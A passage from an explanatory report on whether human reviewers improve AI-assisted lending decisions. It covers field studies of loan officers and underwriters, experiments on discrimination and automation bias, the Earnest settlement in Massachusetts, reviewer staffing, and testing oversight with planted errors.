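| Decision fell in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

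The top five rows concern soft information. In one case, an officer learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. A model might treat the debt as a sign of trouble.

Many of the losses involve agency problems, where employees have reasons to act against the company's interest. Officers may favour people from their home area, or approve weak applications to catch up with colleagues. The company encouraged this competition by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. The officers who were supposed to check on staff also visited those in remote areas less often.

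Chen and colleagues attribute most of the other losses to algorithm aversion and fatigue. They treat a request for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of aversion, but such a request would have exposed the missing zero in the nurse's income. Officers may instead have asked for documents because a case already looked suspicious. The effect also loses statistical significance when the analysis includes all the circumstances together, so it is a poor reason to discourage reviewers from opening documents.

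On 1 July 2024 the company introduced pay rules that gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of the officer's recent loans. In the second half of the year, soft information added more to profit, and ties to a borrower's home province or a remote area did less damage. But pressure from colleagues, algorithm aversion and fatigue did more damage. Officers who are held responsible for defaults may trust their own judgement more, including when they shouldn't. The company also separated its lending department from the one that finds customers at about the same time, so the new pay rules may not explain the whole change.

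### Verification at LendingClub

The American online lender LendingClub selected some borrowers at random for verification, which gave a person a chance to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' increases also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. Because a higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, the researchers tested for this effect using a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly recognised risky borrowers.

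Woo and colleagues argue that reviewers did better because they processed the same information differently, but this is hard to establish when reviewers also verify what applicants declare. Suppose an applicant declares an income of $60,000, and the algorithm sets a rate of 12%. A reviewer asks for a tax record, finds an income of $45,000 and raises the rate to 14%. The reviewer's rate will predict default better than the algorithm's, but only because the reviewer had a fact that the algorithm lacked. Matching borrowers on their recorded profiles doesn't remove this difference in information.

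A lender could test the two explanations by rerunning the algorithm with the verified income. If the reviewer's increase no longer predicts default, the gain came from the tax record, and the lender could get most of it by verifying more incomes automatically. If the increase still predicts default, the reviewer noticed something else.

LendingClub verified some borrowers picked at random and others whose cases required it, presumably because something looked unusual. The comparison is fair only if the matching separates these two groups.

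Better prediction also does not mean that every increase was right. Woo and colleagues think reviewers made some increases only out of caution, because they were unsure about the algorithm or worried about their own position. If so, some borrowers who would have repaid anyway paid more because they happened to get a human review.

### Bankers who revise an AI's investment advice

In advice, unlike in lending, the customer makes the final decision, so a reviewer can change both the quality of the advice and how many people follow it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, measured both at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans.

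The researchers trained an AI on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default. It was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts that the AI used, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Each banker first made a recommendation alone, then saw the AI's risk rating and made a final one. The bankers earned money for accurate recommendations.

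The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time. They were right three percentage points less often than the AI alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. But the experiment had only 27 bankers, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a substantial loss of about eight points to a gain of about two.

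In October and November 2021, the researchers offered advice on ten of the loans to customers at two branches. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and some were later paid the real outcome of one of their decisions. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker's version with no mention of AI. The analysis covers 130 customers.

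On the four loans where the AI and the banker had given identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time if they thought a banker had worked on it and 68.3% if they thought it came from an AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier loans. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting a person but did not expect a person's involvement to make the advice more accurate.

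The customers in this experiment benefited because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. In 1,000 decisions, a rise of 10.9 percentage points means 109 more decisions follow the advice. If 70% of the advice is right, 76 of those decisions improve and 33 get worse. If only 40% is right, 44 improve and 65 get worse.

Naming a banker can therefore make bad advice more dangerous. On the four loans where the advice was identical, naming a banker was enough to make customers follow it more often. A bank whose advisers sign off on AI advice without reading it would probably get the same increase in trust, and its customers would be less likely to question a mistake.

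The researchers also gave customers the advice that bankers had given most often for each loan, which removes unusual mistakes. An ordinary customer instead gets the opinion of one banker, who may have a sales target.

### More discretion for some lenders

In late 2018 and early 2019, Costello and colleagues ran their field experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets a business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers all used Credit2B, a credit platform whose neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer.

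On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got the slider described earlier and were told to use it to apply their "expertise and private information". The other half kept the usual screen and could still depart from the recommendation, though their employers often restricted this. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and has no group in which the machine decided alone.

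The suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, which moved credit towards customers with weaker scores. Even so, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than in the control group.

The extra discretion improved credit risk only for very opaque customers, private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. A supplier who has delivered to such a company every week for years may have a lot of information that the model lacks. For other customers, the discretion made no measurable difference. Where suppliers competed for a customer, it made credit risk worse, but later sales rose. Those suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, so some of the bad debts may not have been errors of judgement.

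The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared, so the experiment cannot show how the credit performed over a longer period. Trade credit is also interest-free and short-term, unlike a mortgage. One outcome, the customer's later credit score, comes from the platform's own model, so it is a weaker test than actual payments. One of the researchers served on the platform's advisory board.

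### Which studies counted the AI errors that people corrected

None of these studies reports a detection rate or a false override rate:

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Corrected AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriter or algorithm | Profit, default, interest rate | Not measured |
| Khoei | Underwriter or automated system | Default, loan terms | Not measured |
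| Chen and colleagues | AI alone (estimated) or with an officer | Profit | Not measured |
| Woo and colleagues | Algorithm's price with or without verification | Interest rate, prediction of default | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | AI alone or with a banker | Accuracy, customers' decisions | Only the net effect |
| Costello and colleagues | Less or more discretion | Payments, credit scores, sales | Not measured |

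Profit is a poor measure of whether human review corrects errors. An officer who doubles a sound loan that the AI had already approved may raise profit without correcting any error, while reversing a mistaken refusal of a tiny loan corrects an error but barely changes total profit.

The savings-bank experiment comes closest, because it recorded the AI's advice, the banker's final recommendation and what happened to the loan. Its published averages allow a rough estimate of how often bankers were right when they disagreed with the AI. About 81 of the 270 final recommendations differed from the AI's. If the final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, the bankers were right in about 36 of those cases and wrong in about 45.

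If the AI was wrong on 30% of the loans, as it was on the ten that customers later saw, the bankers corrected about 45% of its errors and made the wrong decision on about 24% of the loans it got right. They had some ability to tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones, but they disagreed with it too often to reduce the total number of errors. These rates are uncertain, and the bankers saw only the AI's risk rating, so they didn't always know when they were contradicting its recommendation.

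### Why people help in some cases and not in others

Private information explains much of the pattern. People added most when they had information the machine lacked, such as a family's willingness to help or a supplier's long experience with a secretive company. The savings-bank experiment fits this explanation, because bankers who saw only the AI's seven facts did not improve on it. The earlier field experiment also fits, because loan evaluators corrected an algorithm selectively and the largest benefits depended on what information they had.

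The LendingClub result could be an exception if reviewers did get more out of the same facts. That would be surprising, because people usually handle large amounts of data worse than software does. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu in which a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender. The officers used fewer facts and gave more weight to conspicuous ones.

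Private information alone is also not enough to improve decisions. Car dealers sometimes told the underwriters things about a borrower that helped the application, but the underwriters' loans still did worse. The dealers wanted to sell cars, so their information wasn't neutral. A reviewer has to verify facts that come from someone with an interest in the outcome.

Effort is harder to separate from information. An officer who writes a long comment may have learned more, worked harder or had an easier case to explain. Chen and colleagues compared cases handled by the same officer, so the pattern isn't only because better officers write more. The weaker results in busy hours suggest that effort matters, but nobody randomly gave some officers more time than others, so the size of the effect is unknown.

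The evidence on incentives is stronger. Underwriters clustered risky loans below a limit that affected their chances of winning business, and officers did worse after falling behind colleagues. The new pay rules reduced some of these problems and worsened others, so a lender that changes how it pays reviewers should check how the change affects their overrides.

Differences between the cases could produce a false result in the Chinese and LendingClub studies, but probably not in the car-loan or trade-credit experiments, which assigned applications or lenders at random. But both experiments tracked only customers who received credit, so they cannot show whether people corrected wrong refusals.

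A person's advantage may shrink once the lender records what they know. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied company loans for which a scorecard produced an initial risk rating and a manager set the final one, sometimes several grades away. An algorithm predicted the manager's final rating with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests that managers rarely relied on anything missing from the file, though it doesn't show that their ratings were right. However, the file included judgements that a person had to make about how well the borrower's company was run.

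The Chinese lender could take a similar step. To study the officers' comments, Chen and colleagues had assistants label 2,000 of them by topic and trained a language model to sort the rest. The lender could feed such labels into its credit model, so that a promise of family support raised the score automatically. An officer would still have to talk to the family and judge whether the promise was sincere.

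## Whether human review prevents discrimination

Human review can raise a lender's profit and still leave one group of customers worse off than another. Most of the studies described so far measured profit, defaults or accuracy across all customers, so they don't show which groups the remaining errors affected. Lawmakers nevertheless rely on human review partly to prevent discrimination. One purpose of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

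*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

### How the experiment worked

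In February 2023, 528 members of the public acted as applicants in a study of hiring and lending. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes for the hiring half, then played a trust game for the lending half. Each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which a fictional project turned into 300 points, and could send back any amount from zero to 300. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and returned 108 points.

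The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The two applicants appeared side by side in a table of six characteristics, and most pairs differed in either gender or nationality. Participants with an AI also saw a grade for each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade for each applicant. In one example, "male" got two pluses and "female" got two minuses.

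Participants could therefore see the discrimination on the screen. The researchers also told them that the generic AI used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Each participant's pay depended on one of the applicants they had chosen, with no reward for choosing fairly. Bankers received whatever that applicant had sent back. Human-resources staff received four points for each sum the applicant solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points.

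### What the participants chose

Participants without an AI favoured women and Germans overall. Those with the fair AI no longer favoured women, but German participants still favoured German applicants. The generic AI shifted choices from women to men and from Italians to Germans.

The size of the gender shift is uncertain. In the 2024 paper, the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the same experiment, repeats this in its summary. But its detailed analysis finds that women still had an advantage overall, though a smaller one, and that only male participants turned against women. The AI's grades for gender had a marginal influence on choices, while its grades for nationality had a clearer one.

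Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have done better by always following it:

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without an AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Participants with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
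| Fair AI, always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Participants with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |

According to the full report, participants without an AI did no better than if they had chosen at random.

An AI that people follow only slightly more often than chance can still pass on its bias. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman for each loan, and the AI always recommends the man. If they follow it 55% of the time, men get 55 of every 100 loans, even though the reviewers overruled the AI in the other 45 cases. The overrides probably made the outcome less discriminatory than the generic AI would have been alone, but choosing applicants at random would also have done that.

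Overriding at random dilutes bias, but it also introduces more errors than it corrects when the AI is usually right. If an AI picks the better applicant in 80 of 100 pairs, and reviewers override 45% of its picks regardless of whether those picks are right, the reviewers correct nine errors and introduce 36.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits the definition of algorithm aversion, since following the AI would have given better results, but it doesn't show that participants distrusted the AI. A banker who always followed the generic AI would have earned only about ten points more on average, or 43 cents, so many may not have tried hard. The researchers also left out pairs whose overall grades differed by more than two levels, so participants never saw the clearest recommendations. Misunderstanding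 is a less likely cause, because 558 of the 1,512 people who started the banking survey failed comprehension questions and were excluded.

Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, with or without an AI. The researchers had worried that an accurate AI might make such preferences more damaging, because biased reviewers who misjudge applicants sometimes mistakenly pick someone they would normally discriminate against, and good predictions would prevent these mistakes. The researchers found no sign of this, as preferences had about the same influence in all three conditions.

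Participants misjudged both the fairness of the AIs and their own reliance on them. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't. A lender therefore can't use a staff survey to find out whether its reviewers notice bias or how much they depend on the system.

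### What participants said afterwards

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, seven of whom also joined group workshops. Participants generally put their employer's interests first and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective to take, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

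Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They thought they were better than it at judging special circumstances and personal qualities, but they had no feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. The thirteen volunteers cannot represent all bankers and may be unusually interested in AI. Their answers still suggest that telling reviewers about a bias may not be enough, because a reviewer who notices that a model gives women lower scores may assume that management wants this.

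Written guidance could rule out predicted profit as an excuse for giving a lower grade because of gender or nationality, but it would not help with a bias the reviewer can't see.

### How far the results carry over to real lending

The trust game measured generosity more than creditworthiness. Applicants always had enough points to repay and faced no penalty for keeping them. Real borrowers sign a contract and often default because they lose a job or fall ill. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well bankers judge default risk, or of how large the shift against women or Italians would be in a bank.

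The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair AI. In the lending half, it classified 91.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI. The researchers warn that these figures may be too optimistic because they did not use a separate test set. Participants who followed the generic AI were doing what their pay rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to recognise discrimination or recognised it and went along with it. Bankers with sales or default targets face a similar conflict, although a real bank also has to obey anti-discrimination law.

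In other ways, the participants had an easier task than real reviewers. They saw two applicants side by side, in a table that also showed the generic AI's grades for gender and nationality. A lender's model is more likely to discriminate through a **proxy**, a characteristic such as postcode or college that differs between groups. A reviewer who sees one file and a plausible reason for the decision has much less evidence of discrimination. If people don't correct a bias they have been told about, they are unlikely to correct one that nobody has noticed.

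But participants lacked the documents and contact with applicants that make real reviewers useful, so they could not have found a mistyped income or an unrecorded severance payment. If such errors mostly affect one group, correcting them can reduce discrimination even when the reviewer never thinks about groups.

Bankers who decided without an AI showed no significant bias by gender or nationality, so the fair AI had little bias to correct among them. The experiment is good evidence that knowing about a bias does not reliably lead reviewers to resist it, but only weak evidence of how much discrimination they would let through at a lender.

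### Earlier and later studies

In experiments reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to make predictions about borrowers and criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. Participants could not judge how accurate the score was, did not adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance, and showed bias in how they used it.

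In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 people make simulated government decisions. Seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about granting loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In a separate task about detaining defendants before trial, the score made participants react more strongly to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The loan result doesn't measure discrimination, but it shows that a risk score can change how much risk people accept as well as how well they estimate it. A bank could therefore improve its risk scores and still wrongly refuse more loans.

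A newer field study of recruitment points to the opposite conclusion. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could review the suggestions before doing their own search, or skip them.

The researchers calculated the shares of women and men in the database whom recruiters contacted, then divided the women's share by the men's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the AI and 0.85 when they looked at its suggestions first. In the second case, the ratio was 0.79 among the people they picked from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they then found themselves.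 The recruiters therefore reduced the AI's bias partly by not always picking its top suggestions and partly by adding candidates it had not suggested.

The comparison between recruiters with and without the AI is less certain because recruiters chose when to use it. They may have skipped it for difficult vacancies or in particular industries, where the ratio would have differed anyway. The ratio also compares all men and women in the database regardless of qualifications, so it doesn't show whether recruiters contacted better candidates. One of the researchers works for Jobindex.

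This result may differ from the Joint Research Centre's because the work was organised differently. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, while the Centre's experiment displayed gender and let people act on their preferences. Jobindex recruiters also worked with whole lists and typically contacted 15 to 25 people, so they could choose a varied group. A loan reviewer who approves or refuses one applicant can't make up for a biased list by adding someone the AI overlooked. Lenders can hide irrelevant personal details more easily than they can have reviewers search through a list.

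*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found signs of automation bias in the review of requests for court rulings against people who have not responded to a debt claim. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw it tended to reach the right answer slightly less often than people who worked without it. Whether reviewers trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task, so a lender can't assume from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that its own reviewers will be too sceptical.

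### Why a reviewer can't see a disparity in one file

Suppose a student lender's model uses the default rate at each applicant's college. It estimates a 10.5% default risk for one applicant, above the 9% cut-off, and the case screen lists "high default rate at college: +2 points". Without that factor, the estimate would be 8.5% and the lender would approve the loan.

Every figure in the file is correct, and the reason sounds sensible. The reviewer could object only if they knew that graduates of this college repay as well as other people with the same income and debts, or that the factor mostly pushes Black applicants over the cut-off. That evidence is in other applicants' files, as it was with the engineer's short credit history.

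Reading many files does not make it much easier for a reviewer to detect discrimination. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of another, an ordinary statistical test needs about 1,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 15 minutes a file, one reviewer would take about five months to read all 3,000, and would have to record each applicant's group and the decision. If 20 reviewers split the files equally, each would see only 150.

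Reviewers who check only refusals can't calculate an approval rate. They might notice that half the refused applicants are women, but they can't tell whether women are refused at a higher rate than men unless they know whether women make up half of all applicants or a third. Those figures are on the supervisor's dashboard, which compares approval rates between groups.

It is also hard to say what the unbiased decision would have been in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing the right outcome, which is particularly difficult for questions of fairness, where the accepted answer may change.

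Reviewing decisions one by one can reduce discrimination even if nobody notices the pattern. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 60 women and 30 men, and reviewers correct 40% of the errors in each group. That leaves 36 women and 18 men, so the gap narrows from 30 people to 18. But if reviewers find men's explanations more convincing and correct 50% of the men's cases and 30% of the women's, 42 women and 15 men remain. Both groups are better off than without review, but women make up 74% of the people wrongly refused, up from 67%.

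A lender therefore has to test the model and also measure outcomes after reviewers have made their changes. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit that ran the experiment, recommends monitoring these outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

Data on a single reviewer may not be enough to show whether that reviewer treats men and women differently. A reviewer who reads 28 files a day decides about 6,200 a year. If half the applicants are women, and the reviewer overturns 4% of the AI's decisions on men and 3% of those on women, a standard test on a year's decisions would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. The lender should first pool the figures for all reviewers, then look at individual records for explanations.

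### The Massachusetts settlement

A US settlement shows how a model and its reviewers can both create a risk of discrimination. The student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (10 July 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

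The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out what the state believes happened. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the models on both approvals and interest rates. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters five pages of factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them. Underwriters could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

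Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Internal messages showed underwriters unsure what to decide, and included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The settlement gives no figures on whether these decisions hurt one racial group more than another, and the state alleges that Earnest never tested them for this.

Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans used the default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. An underwriter reading one application would have seen information about the college, but not the alleged disparity between groups.

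Another alleged problem was an automatic rule that, until June 2023, refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, which gives permanent residence. The rule applied before they could submit a full application, so nobody had assessed whether they could repay. The problem would have been obvious to a reviewer from any one of these refusals, without statistics, but a review that begins with completed applications does not include the people the rule refused.

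The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If a model learns from overrides, a reviewer's bias can affect applicants the reviewer never meets, even after the reviewer is removed from the process. Before training a model on past decisions, a lender should check those decisions for disparities and, where possible, train the model on repayment data instead.

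Human review also failed to produce reliable explanations. When software could not generate a specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to work one out without knowing how the model had reached its decision. Other employees chose reasons from a menu that lacked some of the real ones. A supervisor who checked the recorded reasons for discrimination would have been using false data.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and automatic rules every year, and to check annually whether human underwriting decisions comply with anti-discrimination law. It does not require a person to review more loans. Earnest must also train its underwriters, control their overrides and keep records of their decisions for at least four years. For the models, those records must include the inputs, the prediction, how Earnest used the prediction and, for approved loans, the repayment history. A supervisor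 could use these records to compare the model's recommendations with the underwriters' decisions for each group of applicants, which was impossible before because the override records were missing.

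## Staffing the review and testing whether it catches errors

A lender can train its reviewers and record every override, as Earnest now has to, and still not know whether the reviewers catch errors. Their ability to catch errors depends first on how much time they have for each file.

### How many files a reviewer can check

Suppose a lender's system refers 10,000 cases a month to five reviewers, who each work 20 seven-hour days. Together they have 700 hours, or about four minutes per case. If breaks, meetings and phone calls take up a quarter of the day, about three minutes remain. That is too little time to read a payslip and several months of bank statements, so reviewers will skip documents and rely on the AI's recommendation.

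Giving each case 15 minutes would take 18 reviewers. The alternative is to refer fewer cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 500 of the 10,000, and the same five reviewers catch a larger share of errors when they have more time:

| Cases referred | Minutes per case | Wrong decisions among them | Detection rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 400 | 40% | 160 |
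| 2,000 | 21 | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| 500 | 84 | 100 | 65% | 65 |

The detection rates are invented, but any lender faces this trade-off. Reviewers hardly have time to read each case if they get all 10,000, and they never see most of the errors if they get only 500. The lender also has to choose the cases well. If it picked 2,000 at random, they would contain only 100 errors, and reviewers would correct 60, fewer than if they had rushed through all 10,000.

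A system's accuracy doesn't show how well it picks out its doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, a gap that size would mean 960 extra reviews, or 240 hours at 15 minutes each. A lender that compares two vendors only on accuracy would miss this extra work.

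Reviewers should also see some cases that the system did not refer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-assistance payments in which AI flagged suspicious cases. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if staff reviewed flagged cases alone. If staff also carried out ordinary reviews, 27 met it, because the AI could not detect some types of error. In the lending example, a tenth of the reviewers' time would cover 200 randomly chosen cases at 21 minutes each.

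The lender also needs a rule for busy months. If referrals rise by a fifth and nothing else changes, reviewers will have less time for each case, and no report will show that their reviews got worse. With a daily limit on cases per reviewer, the excess cases form a visible queue instead. Letting the AI decide more cases alone would shorten the queue, but *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that doing this under pressure can train people to approve whatever remains. The paper proposes requiring people to review a regular sample of cases and measuring how many errors they catch per unit of reviewing capacity. It has not yet tested its central idea, that conditions around the reviewer predict when reviews get worse.

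### Why attention falls as the AI improves

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who checks 100 files a day has ten errors to find. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, there is only one error a day. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors will then find two in a five-day week, and the other 498 checks will feel like wasted effort.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed fewer but raised more false alarms. At 10%, a majority vote of seven students missed even more than individual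 students did, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. A lender that assigns several reviewers to a file could let any one of them stop the decision, though they would then also stop more correct decisions.

Besides boredom, reviewers can have a sensible reason to check less, which Dell'Acqua models in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The reviewer can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort and get the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking takes away 0.1, so checking is worth 0.9. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth only 0.85, so the reviewer checks and every decision is right. If the AI is 95% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.95, so the reviewer stops checking and 5% of decisions are wrong, which is worse than with the less accurate AI.

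This result depends on careful reviewers being right more often than the AI. If a careful reviewer is right only 80% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, the lender gains when the reviewer stops checking and accepts the AI's answer.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 CVs for a job that required mathematics. The CVs described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each one was at mathematics. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AIs, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate theirs was. After 12 practice cases with feedback, they judged 32 without it. The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average of the recruiters who worked alone:

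| AI the recruiter had | AI alone | Recruiter's correct decisions | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

There is strong evidence that recruiters with the better AI put in less effort. They spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the weaker AI, although all of them could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The evidence that they made worse decisions is weak. The two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the better-AI group did worse, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

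The table also shows that recruiters with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. They were right 74% of the time because they kept overruling it after looking for only 19 seconds. In this experiment, the better AI alone beat every group except the one with almost perfect advice, which only matched it. A lender should therefore buy the better model and give reviewers the cases where they have something to add, although Dell'Acqua concludes that the best results may require a lower-quality AI.

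The experiment took each recruiter about an hour, so it couldn't show what happens after months of the same work. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests are likely to wear down people who supervise AI agents until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This decline can go unnoticed until a serious error gets through. Gaube and colleagues also note that people are badly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

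Effort doesn't always protect reviewers from error either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people judge an older language model's answers to questions outside their expertise, knowing that the model was usually right. After researching online, participants became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, probably because they had looked for support and found it. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The equivalent on a case screen would be to list the best reasons to approve next to a recommendation to refuse.

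Banks started to discuss the problem openly in 2026. In June, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported that bank leaders were beginning to worry about inattentive workers missing mistakes by models that are usually right. In October, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reported similar warnings from bank leaders and academics. Commonwealth Bank invited Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT to speak to its staff, and more than 1,200 attended. Gosline recommended building deliberate pauses into work with AI so that people test its answers before accepting them, according to *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026).

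A pause can be useless if the reviewer just waits for the button to light up. At 100 files a day, a 30-second pause on each also takes 50 minutes. A pause would be more useful if the reviewer had to do something during it, such as type in the monthly income from the payslip before the recommendation appears.

### Targets and blame

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 100 files a day. Accepting a recommendation takes two minutes, while an override takes 20, because the reviewer has to find the document, write a reason and perhaps call the applicant. A reviewer who is behind will accept a refusal they doubt. The lender can avoid this by leaving the time spent on overrides out of the target, or by not setting reviewers a volume target.

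Blame can do the same damage. Suppose reviewers approve 100 applicants whom the AI wanted to refuse, and each has an 8% risk of default. With the earlier figures of €500 profit per repaid loan and €5,000 loss per default, these loans earn the bank €6,000 in total, even though about eight default. If a manager demands an explanation for each default but never asks about the refusals that reviewers left in place, the reviewers will soon stop approving such applicants.

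Managers should therefore examine a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, as well as cases where the reviewer overrode it, and judge both by what the reviewer could have known at the time.

Bonuses need the same balance. If reviewers earn money for each error they catch, they can profit by overriding nearly everything, so the bonus has to fall when they change a right decision. Right decisions are far more common in live work, so the lender has to weight the rate of errors caught and the rate of right decisions changed by how often each kind of decision occurs. New pay rules had mixed effects at the Chinese small-business lender, so it is worth testing reviewers before and after any such change.

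### How to run the test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the oversight that the AI Act requires. One is a checklist audit of whether staff have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. A lender can pass this audit even if its reviewers catch no errors. The other has people oversee the system for a set time and measures whether they detect its errors and override it correctly. This test costs much more and needs people who know how to run experiments.

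The lender first has to **plant cases with known errors**. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, suggests a sequence that works for loan files too. Experienced analysts take a closed file and establish the right decision from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer. They keep that version as a reference and then change one thing:

| Planted error | AI's wrong decision | Where the reviewer can find the truth |
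|---|---|---|
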